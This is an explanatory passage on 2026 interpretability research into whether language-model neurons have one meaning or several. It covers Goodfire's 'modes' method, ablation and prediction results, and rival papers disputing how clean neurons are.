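Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly reply to Nanda in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata and published by Goodfire on 10 November. The paper traces which earlier neurons drive each activation of a neuron and which later ones use the result, then groups similar cases into "modes", rather than starting with whether the texts that activate the neuron look alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model, most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The same method could determine how 4e:55 is wired. If cat faces and car fronts activate it through the same inputs and it affects the same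 later neurons in both cases, they belong to one mode.

The paper's results also support giving less weight to weak activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. As with other detection scores, most positive predictions on ordinary text could still be wrong if the neuron seldom fires.

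Other researchers disagree about how clean neurons are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, but *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A test set with no text about tornadoes would show only the Colorado mode. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues, in reply to both Goodfire texts, that the choice of test text matters because researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.
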